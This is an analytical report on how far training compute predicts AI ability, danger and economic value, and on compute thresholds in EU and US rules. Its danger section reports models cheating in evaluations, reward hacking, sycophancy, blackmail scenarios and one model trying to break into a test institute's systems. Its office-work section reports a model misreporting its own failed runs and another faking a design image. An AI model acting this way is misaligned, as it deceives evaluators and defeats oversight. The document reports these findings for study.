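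Language models can also be specialised. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths word problems. Erben and colleagues cite experiments in which extra training on synthetic problems raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45% to 68%, using about 2% more compute. Small models trained this way seem to lack the flexibility of larger models across subjects.

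The gap between compute and usefulness is widest in biology. AlphaFold 2, also from DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Epoch AI estimates that it took 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, about a hundredth of GPT-3's compute and less than a ten-thousandth of Llama 3.1 405B's. A general threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would not cover such a model, whatever risks it might pose.

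Compute is not much better at ranking protein models against each other. RoseTTAFold, an academic model released seven months after AlphaFold 2's success became known, scored about 80% on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates RoseTTAFold's training compute at 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, from 64 chips running for four weeks at 30% utilisation. By that estimate, it used less compute than AlphaFold 2. But the estimate implies a peak speed of about 3 × 10¹³ operations a second per chip, and the same chips can reach 1.25 × 10¹⁴ with their specialised matrix units. At that peak and the same utilisation, RoseTTAFold would have taken about 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly twice as much as AlphaFold 2, so which model used more compute depends on an assumption about how the team used its chips.

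### Which comparisons are meaningful

Training compute helps compare the ability of models that do the same kind of work and learned it in similar ways. The more the models differ in these respects, the larger the gap in compute must be before it is evidence of a difference in ability.

| Models compared | What a difference in training compute indicates |
|---|---|
| Different sizes of one family, trained the same way | Usually the order of ability, and roughly the size of the gap |
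| General models of the same year from different developers | The order, if the difference is well over tenfold |
| Mixture-of-experts and dense models | The order, after allowing at least a twofold advantage for the mixture of experts |
| A distilled model and one trained without a teacher | Little, unless the teacher and the amount of its output are known |
| Models for different domains | Training cost, but not ability |

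Premise 4 fails for models distilled from much larger teachers. It holds better for the largest general models, since a developer at the frontier has no stronger outside model to learn from. Even there, the compute count can leave out the specialist models used to train a model such as DeepSeek-V4, and developers release small versions of frontier models under similar names. Most public charts of training compute mix distilled models with the largest general models, which makes compute look like a worse guide to capability at the frontier than it is.

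## Whether training compute tracks danger

Premise 5 is that measured ability tracks danger and economic value. Regulators care most about danger, which can mean three things. A model may have a dangerous ability, such as finding security holes in other people's software. It may tend to misbehave, such as by cheating on its tasks. Or it may pose an actual risk, which also depends on who can use it and how well the possible victims are protected. The evidence links compute closely to some dangerous abilities, but only loosely to bad tendencies and actual risk.

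### Hazardous knowledge

The most direct evidence comes from *Safetywashing* (2024), named for the practice of presenting a gain in general ability as progress on safety. To find out which safety tests are prone to this, Ren, Basart and colleagues compared 26 chat models' results on each test with a single score for general ability, derived from 12 benchmarks. They then compared the safety results with training compute for the 21 models whose compute they could find or estimate.

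The table below uses Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings of the same models. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if they are exactly reversed and about 0 if they are unrelated. With five models, swapping two neighbours in one of two identical rankings lowers it from 1 to 0.9. A higher test score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that models with more ability or compute tended to do worse on safety.

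| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with ability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Little hazardous knowledge | −0.88 | −0.91 |
| WMDP, chemistry | Little hazardous knowledge | −0.81 | −0.83 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Little hazardous knowledge | −0.86 | −0.86 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves well in text adventure games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
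| Human jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite tricks | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Few social stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |

WMDP is a set of questions on knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Models trained with more compute scored much higher on it, and compute predicted the scores about as well as general ability did. This is expected, since a model that learns more biology in general will also learn more of the dangerous parts.

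A regulator would find a weaker link than the study suggests, for two reasons. The models varied widely in size, starting at half a billion parameters, and a wider range produces higher correlations. They were also small by today's standards. Llama 3 70B, one of the two most capable models that Ren and colleagues list in their main text, took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule, below every general threshold now in force. WMDP tests only knowledge. Building a weapon also takes materials and practical skill, and a model that can answer questions about a cyberattack may be unable to carry one out.

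### The tendency to misbehave

Ren and colleagues' results for behaviour are much less uniform. Models with more compute were more sycophantic, and the correlation of −0.67 across 21 models is unlikely to be chance. But the correlations with compute for jailbreaks, stereotypes and MACHIAVELLI could be chance, because unrelated rankings of 21 models often give correlations of up to about 0.43 in either direction. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of knowledge track ability while tests of behaviour often do not, though they advise measuring each test instead of relying on that distinction.

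Later studies are only partial replications because they compare behaviour with ability, not compute. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models choose harmful actions. Its safety score correlated at only about 0.10 with the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and measured their ability with MMLU and GPQA. In fictional scenarios that gave a model a reason to blackmail someone or leak secrets, more able models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. The correlation shrank to −0.16, which could easily be chance, when they extended the comparison to 40 models. A relationship between two of their safety tests also disappeared, from −0.64 with seven models to 0.02 with 18. Ren and colleagues' sycophancy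 result could be equally fragile, since it also rests on 21 models.

Wang and colleagues' data include something close to a controlled comparison, between Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B. The two models are the same size and were trained on about the same amount of text, so their training compute is nearly equal. Their GPQA scores are similar, at 46.7% and 50.0%. On AgentHarm, which tests whether models will carry out harmful multi-step tasks, Llama 3.1 70B met 22% of the grading criteria and Llama 3.3 70B met 61%. Part of the gap may reflect a difference in skill, because AgentHarm gives a model the same credit for failing at a harmful task as for refusing it. But a near-threefold difference at nearly equal compute suggests that post-training has a large effect on AgentHarm scores.

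The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly found no clear trend between a model's ability and how often it cheated. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models analysed, from OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes broke those rules. AISI thinks the rate of cheating depends largely on the details of each model's training. The type of cheating also seemed to depend on the developer. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's models mostly attacked other systems or searched the internet for answers, while Anthropic's got around restrictions on the environment they ran in.

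Even if models keep cheating at the same rate, their cheating can become more dangerous as they improve. A configuration error made one AISI test impossible to solve, and a model taking it ran code on an outside internet service to try to break into the institute's own systems. The attempt failed because those systems were secure. A weaker model with the same tendency might not have found this approach, and a stronger one might have succeeded.

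### Why nobody can fit a line through Gray Swan's results

The widest recent comparison comes from Gray Swan, an AI security company that launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing the task. As iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports, the rates across 25 scenarios included the following:

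| Model | Developer | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and all five models are recent and come from leading developers. None of the five has a published training compute figure, so the rates can't be plotted against published compute.

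Even with perfect compute figures, a line through these points would be hard to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, so most of the variation is between companies. If those two companies also train with more compute than the rest, the line would show cheating falling as compute rises, even though the cause might be how they reward their models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that models often learn to cheat in training, when passing a check earns a reward whether or not the model did the work. To separate the two causes, researchers would need several models from one developer, trained with very different amounts of compute but the same post-training.

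The rates also depend on the choice of scenarios. Anthropic warns that a low rate in its own audits may only mean that the auditors did not find the situation most likely to make that model misbehave. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test.

Models also do not have a single dangerous tendency that compute could predict. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the best results in the tracker on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Attackers succeeded against them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. But a different Google model had the worst of the listed results on another benchmark.

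Even a low rate of cheating can be unsafe if an agent has many chances to cheat. At Astra's rate of 0.8%, an agent that met 100 opportunities in a day, each as tempting as Gray Swan's scenarios, would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰).

### From ability to actual risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Other industries set limits in these terms. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for such limits.

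Much can change while training compute stays fixed. Suppose 1,000 people try to use a model for a cyberattack each year, and each person it helps becomes 2 percentage points more likely to succeed.

| Situation | People the model helps | Added chance of success | Extra attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's safeguards stop 99% of attempts | 10 | 2 points | 0.2 |
| Someone publishes the model without safeguards | 1,000 | 2 points | 20 |
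| The same, but the targets improve their defences | 1,000 | 0.5 points | 5 |

The risk varies a hundredfold between the first two rows, although the model and its training compute are the same. Access is similarly important in practice. Gray Swan found that open-weight models, which run without the developer's supervision, were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argue that compute correlates with loss, loss with ability, and ability with risk. If each correlation were 0.9 and the errors at each step were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.9³, or 0.73, and compute would explain about half of the variation in risk. With correlations of 0.7, it would explain only 12%. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation between ability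 and risk. Heim and Koessler add that more capable models make fewer accidental errors, but that there is too little data to tell whether this outweighs the greater harm these models can do.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler nevertheless make what has become the standard argument for compute thresholds. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and propose using it only to decide which models regulators should hear about and test. The safety measures a developer must take would then depend on the test results.

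They reason that the burden of a rule should match the quality of the measure that triggers it. A crude measure is acceptable if it leads only to a notification and some tests, but an expensive or permanent restriction needs a more precise one. Other regulators work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and carries out a full ecological assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, although a platform's size is a weak indicator of how harmful it is.

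Heim and Koessler also argue that training compute is hard to manipulate. A developer can adjust a model to score badly on a particular test without making it less useful, but training it with less compute generally makes it worse.

Hooker argued in 2024 that such compute thresholds were likely to fail. Governments had not justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP over any other number. Some harms that grow with scale, such as toxic output and leaks of private training data, already appear in models far below either threshold. Researchers are also poor at predicting which abilities will emerge at a given scale, so nobody can know whether a threshold is in the right place.

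Hooker also objects that, under a compute threshold, two models trained with the same number of operations count as equally risky even if only one has had safety training. The two Llama models are close to a real example of this. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based on Hooker's essay, contrasts compute thresholds with those for low birth weight, which doctors have good evidence is directly related to harm. Hooker led Cohere's research laboratory at the time, and Cohere had an interest in the rules because it develops language models.

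Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay overlooks the purpose of thresholds and misdescribes the laws that contain them. A threshold used as a filter doesn't need to distinguish a safer model from a more dangerous one of the same size, because both would then be tested. The safer model would undergo some unnecessary testing.

This reply addresses the problem of models wrongly included, but not that of dangerous models that fall below the threshold and go untested. Hooker's better examples concern these missed models. Longer thinking, search tools and long documents supplied by the user can all improve a finished model without adding training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) similarly argues that inference compute could lift a model below a threshold to the level of those above it. Counting inference compute towards the threshold would not easily solve this, because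 whether a model exceeded it would then depend on how someone used the model.

Both sides cite the same estimate, that improvements made after pre-training are equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but they draw opposite conclusions. Hooker concludes that a compute threshold ignores a large part of what makes a model risky. Heim and Koessler think regulators can account for these improvements by setting the threshold about ten times lower, since they did not expect them to make up for several generations of growth in compute. Epoch AI's tenfold estimate for reasoning training falls within the range, which favours Heim and Koessler, but Epoch's estimate had a wide enough spread that a tenfold margin would not cover every case.

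Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training compute has held up less well. They gave it partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1%, but reasoning training has since grown to rival pre-training in some models. A year after giving this advice, Heim co-authored the study by Erben and colleagues, who also count later training and acknowledge that the link between pre-training compute and ability has weakened.

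Much of the disagreement is about whether the most dangerous new abilities will appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, defended thresholds by arguing that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That described the time well, but GPT-5 and some of the 2026 Claude models have since broken the pattern.

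### Biological models

Specialised biological models, such as AlphaFold 2, are the clearest case of a possible danger that a general threshold misses. Heim and Koessler report that such models need about one-hundredth as much compute as general models. Data quality also matters more to their ability, and there is little research on how they improve with scale.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

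Hooker points out that one biological model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded the lower threshold by a factor of six without clearly posing more risk than earlier ones. A developer could also easily avoid this threshold by keeping biological sequences just below half of the training data. Only the general threshold, which was 1,000 times higher, would then apply.

A compute threshold low enough to cover these tools would also affect many people. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10²⁶ FLOP run cost about $70 million in 2024, assuming cheap chip rental. At the same price per FLOP, a 10²³ FLOP run would cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute thresholds make sense for such tools. A rule based on what a tool can do, or on access to the most dangerous biological data, would be more likely to identify the risky ones.

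### Where the thresholds stand

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The model's developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. This is close to the filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, because a developer can try to show that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

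The Act aims to cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but frontier models now use far more training compute than they did when legislators chose the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. Training Grok 4 took about 50 times the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed the threshold by the end of 2028, and that their number will grow faster each year.

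If the number of models grew at a steady percentage rate from Epoch AI's count of 33 in mid-2025 to the 2028 projection, it would be about 60 now. This is a rough estimate, because the two sources may count models differently and the compute of many closed models is unknown.

Erben and colleagues advise covering only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which implies a higher threshold, since the current one already covered more than that when they published. They also propose reviewing the threshold at regular intervals. The Act provides for the Commission to update it as technology changes.

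As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to doing so, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported this four months before the rules became enforceable, and expected tens of models to exceed the threshold in the following months. One difficulty is that companies want to know in advance which rules will apply to them, which is harder if the threshold keeps changing.

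California and New York have set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP, the general figure in Biden's order. No model had been trained with that much compute when the order was issued. Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would exceed the threshold by the start of 2027, but the current number may be lower because Anthropic has kept most of its 2026 models below it.

### If leading models stay below 10²⁶ FLOP

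A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would exclude the Claude models that advanced the frontier with less compute, but include a new model built exactly like Grok-3, which is now almost two years behind the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is probably above the threshold. Two companies with comparable models could therefore have different duties because one trains more efficiently.

How much this matters depends on how a rule is written. If its duties apply to any company that has trained a model above the compute threshold, they also cover that company's smaller models, but if they apply model by model, efficient models below the threshold are exempt. The EU's lower threshold probably still covers most, but perhaps not all, of the Claude models in question.

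A compute threshold in the middle of the range that leading developers use is also easier to avoid than Heim and Koessler suggest. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP could cut it by a tenth to stay under 10²⁶. By Mertens and colleagues' estimate of the effect of compute, a model that would have scored 50% on MMLU-Pro would lose less than one percentage point. Reducing compute makes a model worse, as Heim and Koessler say, but a small reduction makes it only slightly worse. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose the size of its runs to stay under a threshold.

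Lowering the line would bring the efficient models back in, but by how much depends on the regulator's goal. To keep pace with the ability that 10²⁶ FLOP would have bought in late 2023, the threshold would have to fall as methods improve:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Equivalent threshold after three years | Cost of such a run at 2024 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $2.6 million |
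| 10-fold | 10²³ FLOP | $70,000 |

A rule set at the lower of these levels would cover small companies and universities. A regulator who only wants to examine the 10 to 20 most advanced models instead has to keep raising the threshold, because the number of models above any fixed threshold keeps growing.

Hooker suggests replacing the fixed compute threshold with a percentile, so that the rule always covers a set share of the models released in a year, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index. A percentile of compute alone would keep the number of covered models manageable, but it would still rank an efficient frontier model below a larger, weaker one.

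## Whether training compute tracks economic value

The other half of premise 5 is that measured ability tracks economic value. Value can mean the time a model saves a worker, the paid work it completes on its own, the revenue it brings its developer, or its effect on total economic output. These can differ widely. A model whose translations always need correcting may still save a translator half an hour a day, although no client would pay for the uncorrected translations. A free model can be worth a lot to its users and earn its developer nothing.

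### Translators with thirteen models

The most direct evidence on how much language models help workers comes from two experiments by Ali Merali, an economist at Yale University. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Merali hired 300 professional translators to translate short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text unaided, to measure their skill, and then five more with either one of 13 language models or none. Merali assigned the models at random so that better translators would not end up with better models. Three experienced professionals graded the translations on a seven-point scale. Participants earned $10 for the set and $2 more for each text with an average grade of at least 6, which gave them a reason to work both fast and well.

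Having any model at all cut the average time per text from 601 seconds to 414. Among the translators who had a model, ten times as much training compute had these effects:

| Outcome | Effect of ten times the compute |
|---|---|
| Time per text | 12.3% less |
| Grade | 0.25 points higher |
| Earnings per minute, with bonuses | 16.1% higher |

The 12.3% saving equals 51 seconds of the average time. A second version of the regression implies a saving of about 9%. It uses the logarithm of time, which gives less weight to a few very slow translators.

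Merali reports that slower translators gained far more from extra compute than faster ones (time savings of 21.1% against 4.9%). Merali seems to have calculated both percentages by dividing the seconds saved by the same average time, about 425 seconds. Slower translators take longer than that, so they probably saved less than 21% of their own time. The faster group's saving could be due to chance.

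Merali's experiment has the same identification problem as regressions on benchmark scores. It randomised which model each translator received, but not how developers had built the models. Newer models tended to have both more compute and better methods, and Merali's regressions leave out release dates, so the 12.3% estimate probably includes some algorithmic progress.

### Consultants, analysts and managers

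In a second paper with the same main title (Merali, 2025, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*), Merali repeated the design with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. The tasks took 26 minutes on average. In one, a manager had to correct an analyst's unreliable report on whether a textile company should expand into Greece. Participants received $15 per task, and another $15 if an expert graded the work at least 5 out of 7.

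The link with compute was much weaker in the second experiment. Ten times the compute was associated with about 6% less time, but a difference at least that large would occur about 30% of the time even if compute had no effect. The standard error implies a 95% interval from 16% less time to 6% more. The translators' result falls inside that interval, so the two experiments are consistent, but the second doesn't establish an effect by itself.

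Merali separates compute from algorithmic progress by subtraction:

1. A regression on release dates gives the total gain, an 8.3% fall in time for each year of model progress.
2. Training compute grew about 6.1-fold a year, which is 0.79 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying by the 6.1% fall in time for each tenfold increase gives 4.8% a year from compute.
3. The remaining 3.5 percentage points count as algorithmic progress.

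On these figures compute accounts for 58% of the gain, although the abstract gives 56%. Neither number deserves much weight. The compute regression again omits release dates, so its slope may already include the effect of better methods. The two regressions also cover different people, because the one on release dates includes workers who had no model. It treats them as if they had one from November 2022, so some of the "yearly progress" is just the benefit of having any AI. Even if the total were exact, the uncertainty in the compute estimate would allow a share anywhere from about −50% to 170%.

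The results on quality are more informative. For the analytical tasks, Merali also had experts grade the models' own answers, with no worker involved.

| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 | Effect of ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | 3.5 | Not applicable |
| Worker with a model | 4.3 | None detectable |
| Model alone | About 3.3 for the weakest, over 6 for the strongest | 0.51 points higher |

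Workers improved the weak models' answers and made the strong models' answers worse. On the same tasks, more compute raised the value of the work models did alone but not the quality of what people produced with them. Perhaps the workers could not tell when an answer was already better than their own. The translators, however, did produce better work with larger models.

AI assistance raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks, but by only $0.34 on tasks that involved other software, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Participants had a chatbot with few tools, so these results are weak evidence about agents in 2026 that operate the software themselves.

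### Freelance projects without a freelancer

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of how well AI can do jobs without a human worker. It consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare an AI agent's files with those a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the judges rate the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

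| Model or agent | Results published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% |
| Grok 4 | October 2025 | 2.1% |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Mid-2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The November figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In 13 months, the best agent went from completing about 6 of the 240 projects to about 99.

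According to Futurism's *A New Paper Tested AI's Ability to Do Actually Online Freelance Work*, no agent in the first round earned more than $1,810 of a possible $143,991. That is 1.3% of the money, about half the best automation rate, which is measured as a share of projects. The gap suggests that the agents mostly succeeded on cheaper projects.

Growth in training compute can explain only part of the rise, unless performance on freelance work improves much more steeply with compute than performance on exam questions does. At the slope Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro, a fivefold increase in compute would have lifted a rate of 2.5% to only about 4%. Better training methods must account for some of the remainder, but the test conditions also changed, giving agents more inference compute and better tools. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*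 describes the mid-2026 set-up, in which each agent had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with over 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its work until satisfied. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project instead of the default $50.

Nobody outside the companies can separate these causes, because the developers have not published the training compute of the 2026 models in the table. Grok 4, which had the largest training run known to Epoch AI, completed about five projects, but under the older conditions.

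METR's time horizon is also limited as a measure of economic value. In METR's software tasks, models succeed less often as the tasks take people longer. The Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that takes people hours, but failed to transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A forecast of longer time horizons therefore can't be used directly to predict how much freelance work AI can take over.

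Grading is another weak point. An automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human judges did. In one of these projects, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, and a judge had to open the 3D file to notice the fake.

### Epoch AI's office work

Staff at Epoch AI have run a similar test on their own jobs. In February 2026, AI agents attempted some of Anson Ho's regular tasks and failed all of them, as Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) extended the test in October to five kinds of work, including graphic design and planning research. They scored each result by the share of listed requirements it met, and the same requirements apply to human employees.

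Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with 65%, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every result. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models the following month. None of them met the standard for employees, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

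An office job with one requirement unmet still needs a person to fix it, much as a ten-digit answer counts only if every digit is right. Artificial Analysis found a wide gap between partial and complete success on its test of long office projects, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of individual criteria but met all of them on 3% of the tasks.

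Steady progress on a benchmark can bring little commercial benefit for years and then a lot within months. Hong and colleagues had to drop one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates chart-making in its daily work.

Benchmarks may still be a fair guide to which model is more useful. Fable 5.1 and Astra were among the strongest models on general indices and also led on Epoch AI's office tasks. But an employer can't tell from a high score whether it can hand the job over to the model. Training compute is a less direct measure of usefulness than benchmark scores, and even its ability to rank models on this kind of work remains untested, because there are no published compute figures for the leading models.

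### Revenue

A developer's revenue is hard to connect to the training compute of any one model. Most developers sell several models, and business customers usually pay by the token, so revenue depends on how much people use a model as well as how good it is. On Artificial Analysis's office projects, the cost per task ranged from about $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Flash to over $31 for Claude Fable 5. If several companies offer the same ability, competition can push the price down towards the cost of running the model, while the benefit to users stays the same.

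Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending shows that the company expects compute to pay for itself, but not that it has done so. If the total includes chips that serve customers, it also rises with demand, so a correlation between compute spending and revenue would arise partly because revenue drives spending.

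### From single tasks to a whole economy

Merali extends the second experiment to the American economy with a method from the economist Daron Acemoglu, which multiplies three numbers:

19.9% of tasks exposed to AI × 175% average productivity gain × 57% labour share of costs ≈ 20%

Merali's calculation gives a predicted rise in productivity over ten years. Merali gets the 175% figure by starting from the 81% increase in base earnings per minute that AI produced in the experiment, and assuming that the time per task keeps falling by 8% a year. The figure is the level after five years, which Merali uses as an average for the decade.

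That starting point is doubtful. The 81% comes from dividing a gain of $0.56 a minute by $0.69, the constant in a regression with controls for profession and task. Workers without AI averaged $0.98 a minute, and the simple difference between the groups is $0.49, or 50%. Earnings per minute also give great weight to a few people who finish very quickly. The average time per task fell by only 6%, which could be due to chance.

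| Starting gain from AI | Predicted ten-year rise |
|---|---|
| 81%, as Merali assumes | 20% |
| 50%, from average earnings per minute | 14% |
| 7%, from average time per task | 7% |

Acemoglu's own inputs give about 0.7%. The fourth input is an estimate that only 23% of the exposed tasks would be profitable to automate within ten years. Merali sets this to 100% because language models cost so little to run. That change alone raises the result from 0.7% to 3.1%, before any improvement in the models. Much of the disagreement between these forecasts therefore comes from assumptions unrelated to training compute.

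Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, includes compute in its economic forecast. In this simulation, investors pay for chips and research, which increase effective compute. AI can then perform more of the economy's tasks, which raises output, and investors can put some of that output into more chips.

GATE's critical assumption is that effective training compute determines the share of tasks AI can automate, up to a level at which AI can automate all of them. Nobody has measured that relationship. Suppose, for illustration, that AI can do 20% of tasks at 10²⁷ FLOP and that the share rises evenly with each tenfold increase in compute. If full automation takes 10³¹ FLOP, the share at 10²⁹ will be 60%. If it takes 10³⁵, the share at 10²⁹ will be 40%. Users can try different values in an online version of GATE to see the consequences of each assumption,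 but they can't learn from it which one is right.

The Remote Labor Index could help researchers fit GATE's curve because it measures the share of real projects that AI systems complete. Researchers would need these results for models with known effective compute.

### The pace of adoption

Even a correct curve would show only what AI can do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than progress in capabilities will. They still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they call the technology transformative. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

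Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. If discovery took three years and trials seven (figures chosen for illustration), cutting discovery to one month would shorten the whole process from 10 years to about 7. A thousandfold increase in compute could not shorten it much further unless it also changed the trials. They want researchers to ask how trials could become faster rather than treat the delay as fixed.

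Many heads of AI companies reportedly hold the opposite view and expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles. The disagreement is largely about whether AI can remove the bottlenecks as well as do the work around them. Better simulations might replace some trials, for example, but regulators would have to accept the results.

Some of the evidence on office work supports the adoption argument. Merali's workers turned excellent drafts into average reports, so the gains from better models never reached an employer. AI can also save one worker time but leave colleagues to fix the output, and adding up the time each worker saves would miss those hours of repair. In a survey by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University, 40% of 1,150 American workers said they had received poor AI-generated work in the previous month, as Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life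 work tasks, study finds*.

The argument is weaker where a buyer can use the finished product without reorganising anything. Epoch AI handed part of its chart-making to a model soon after the model became good enough, and people who hire freelancers online already buy completed work from strangers. In such markets, the jump from 2.5% to 41.3% could affect earnings quickly. In hospitals and other regulated industries, output may depend for years on procedures that more training compute doesn't directly change.

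## Forecasting AI progress from training compute

Forecasting AI progress from compute relies on all six premises, including premise 6, that forecasters can predict how much compute developers will use. The best-known attempt, the draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, is now old enough to check. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated it in 2020, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-3.

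### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra wanted to know when a developer could first afford to train "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The forecast combines four estimates:

1. The compute needed to train such a model with the methods of 2020
2. The rate at which better methods reduce that amount
3. The rate at which compute gets cheaper
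4. The most that a developer would spend on one training run

Transformative AI becomes affordable in the year when a developer can buy enough compute to train it. All four estimates are uncertain, so the result is a probability for each year.

No model in 2020 came close to being transformative, so Cotra used biology to guess how much compute one would need. She assumed that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over a billion seconds (about 32 years), that makes 10²⁴ operations, which is the "lifetime anchor". Her highest estimate, about 10⁴¹, is the number of operations performed by all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. Three anchors between these assume a neural network of roughly the brain's size. They differ in how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on its performance. The longer this takes, the more compute is needed for each piece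 of feedback.

| Anchor | What determines the compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain, from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium-horizon network | Feedback within hours or days | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems in the history of animals | 10% |
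| None of these | | 10% |

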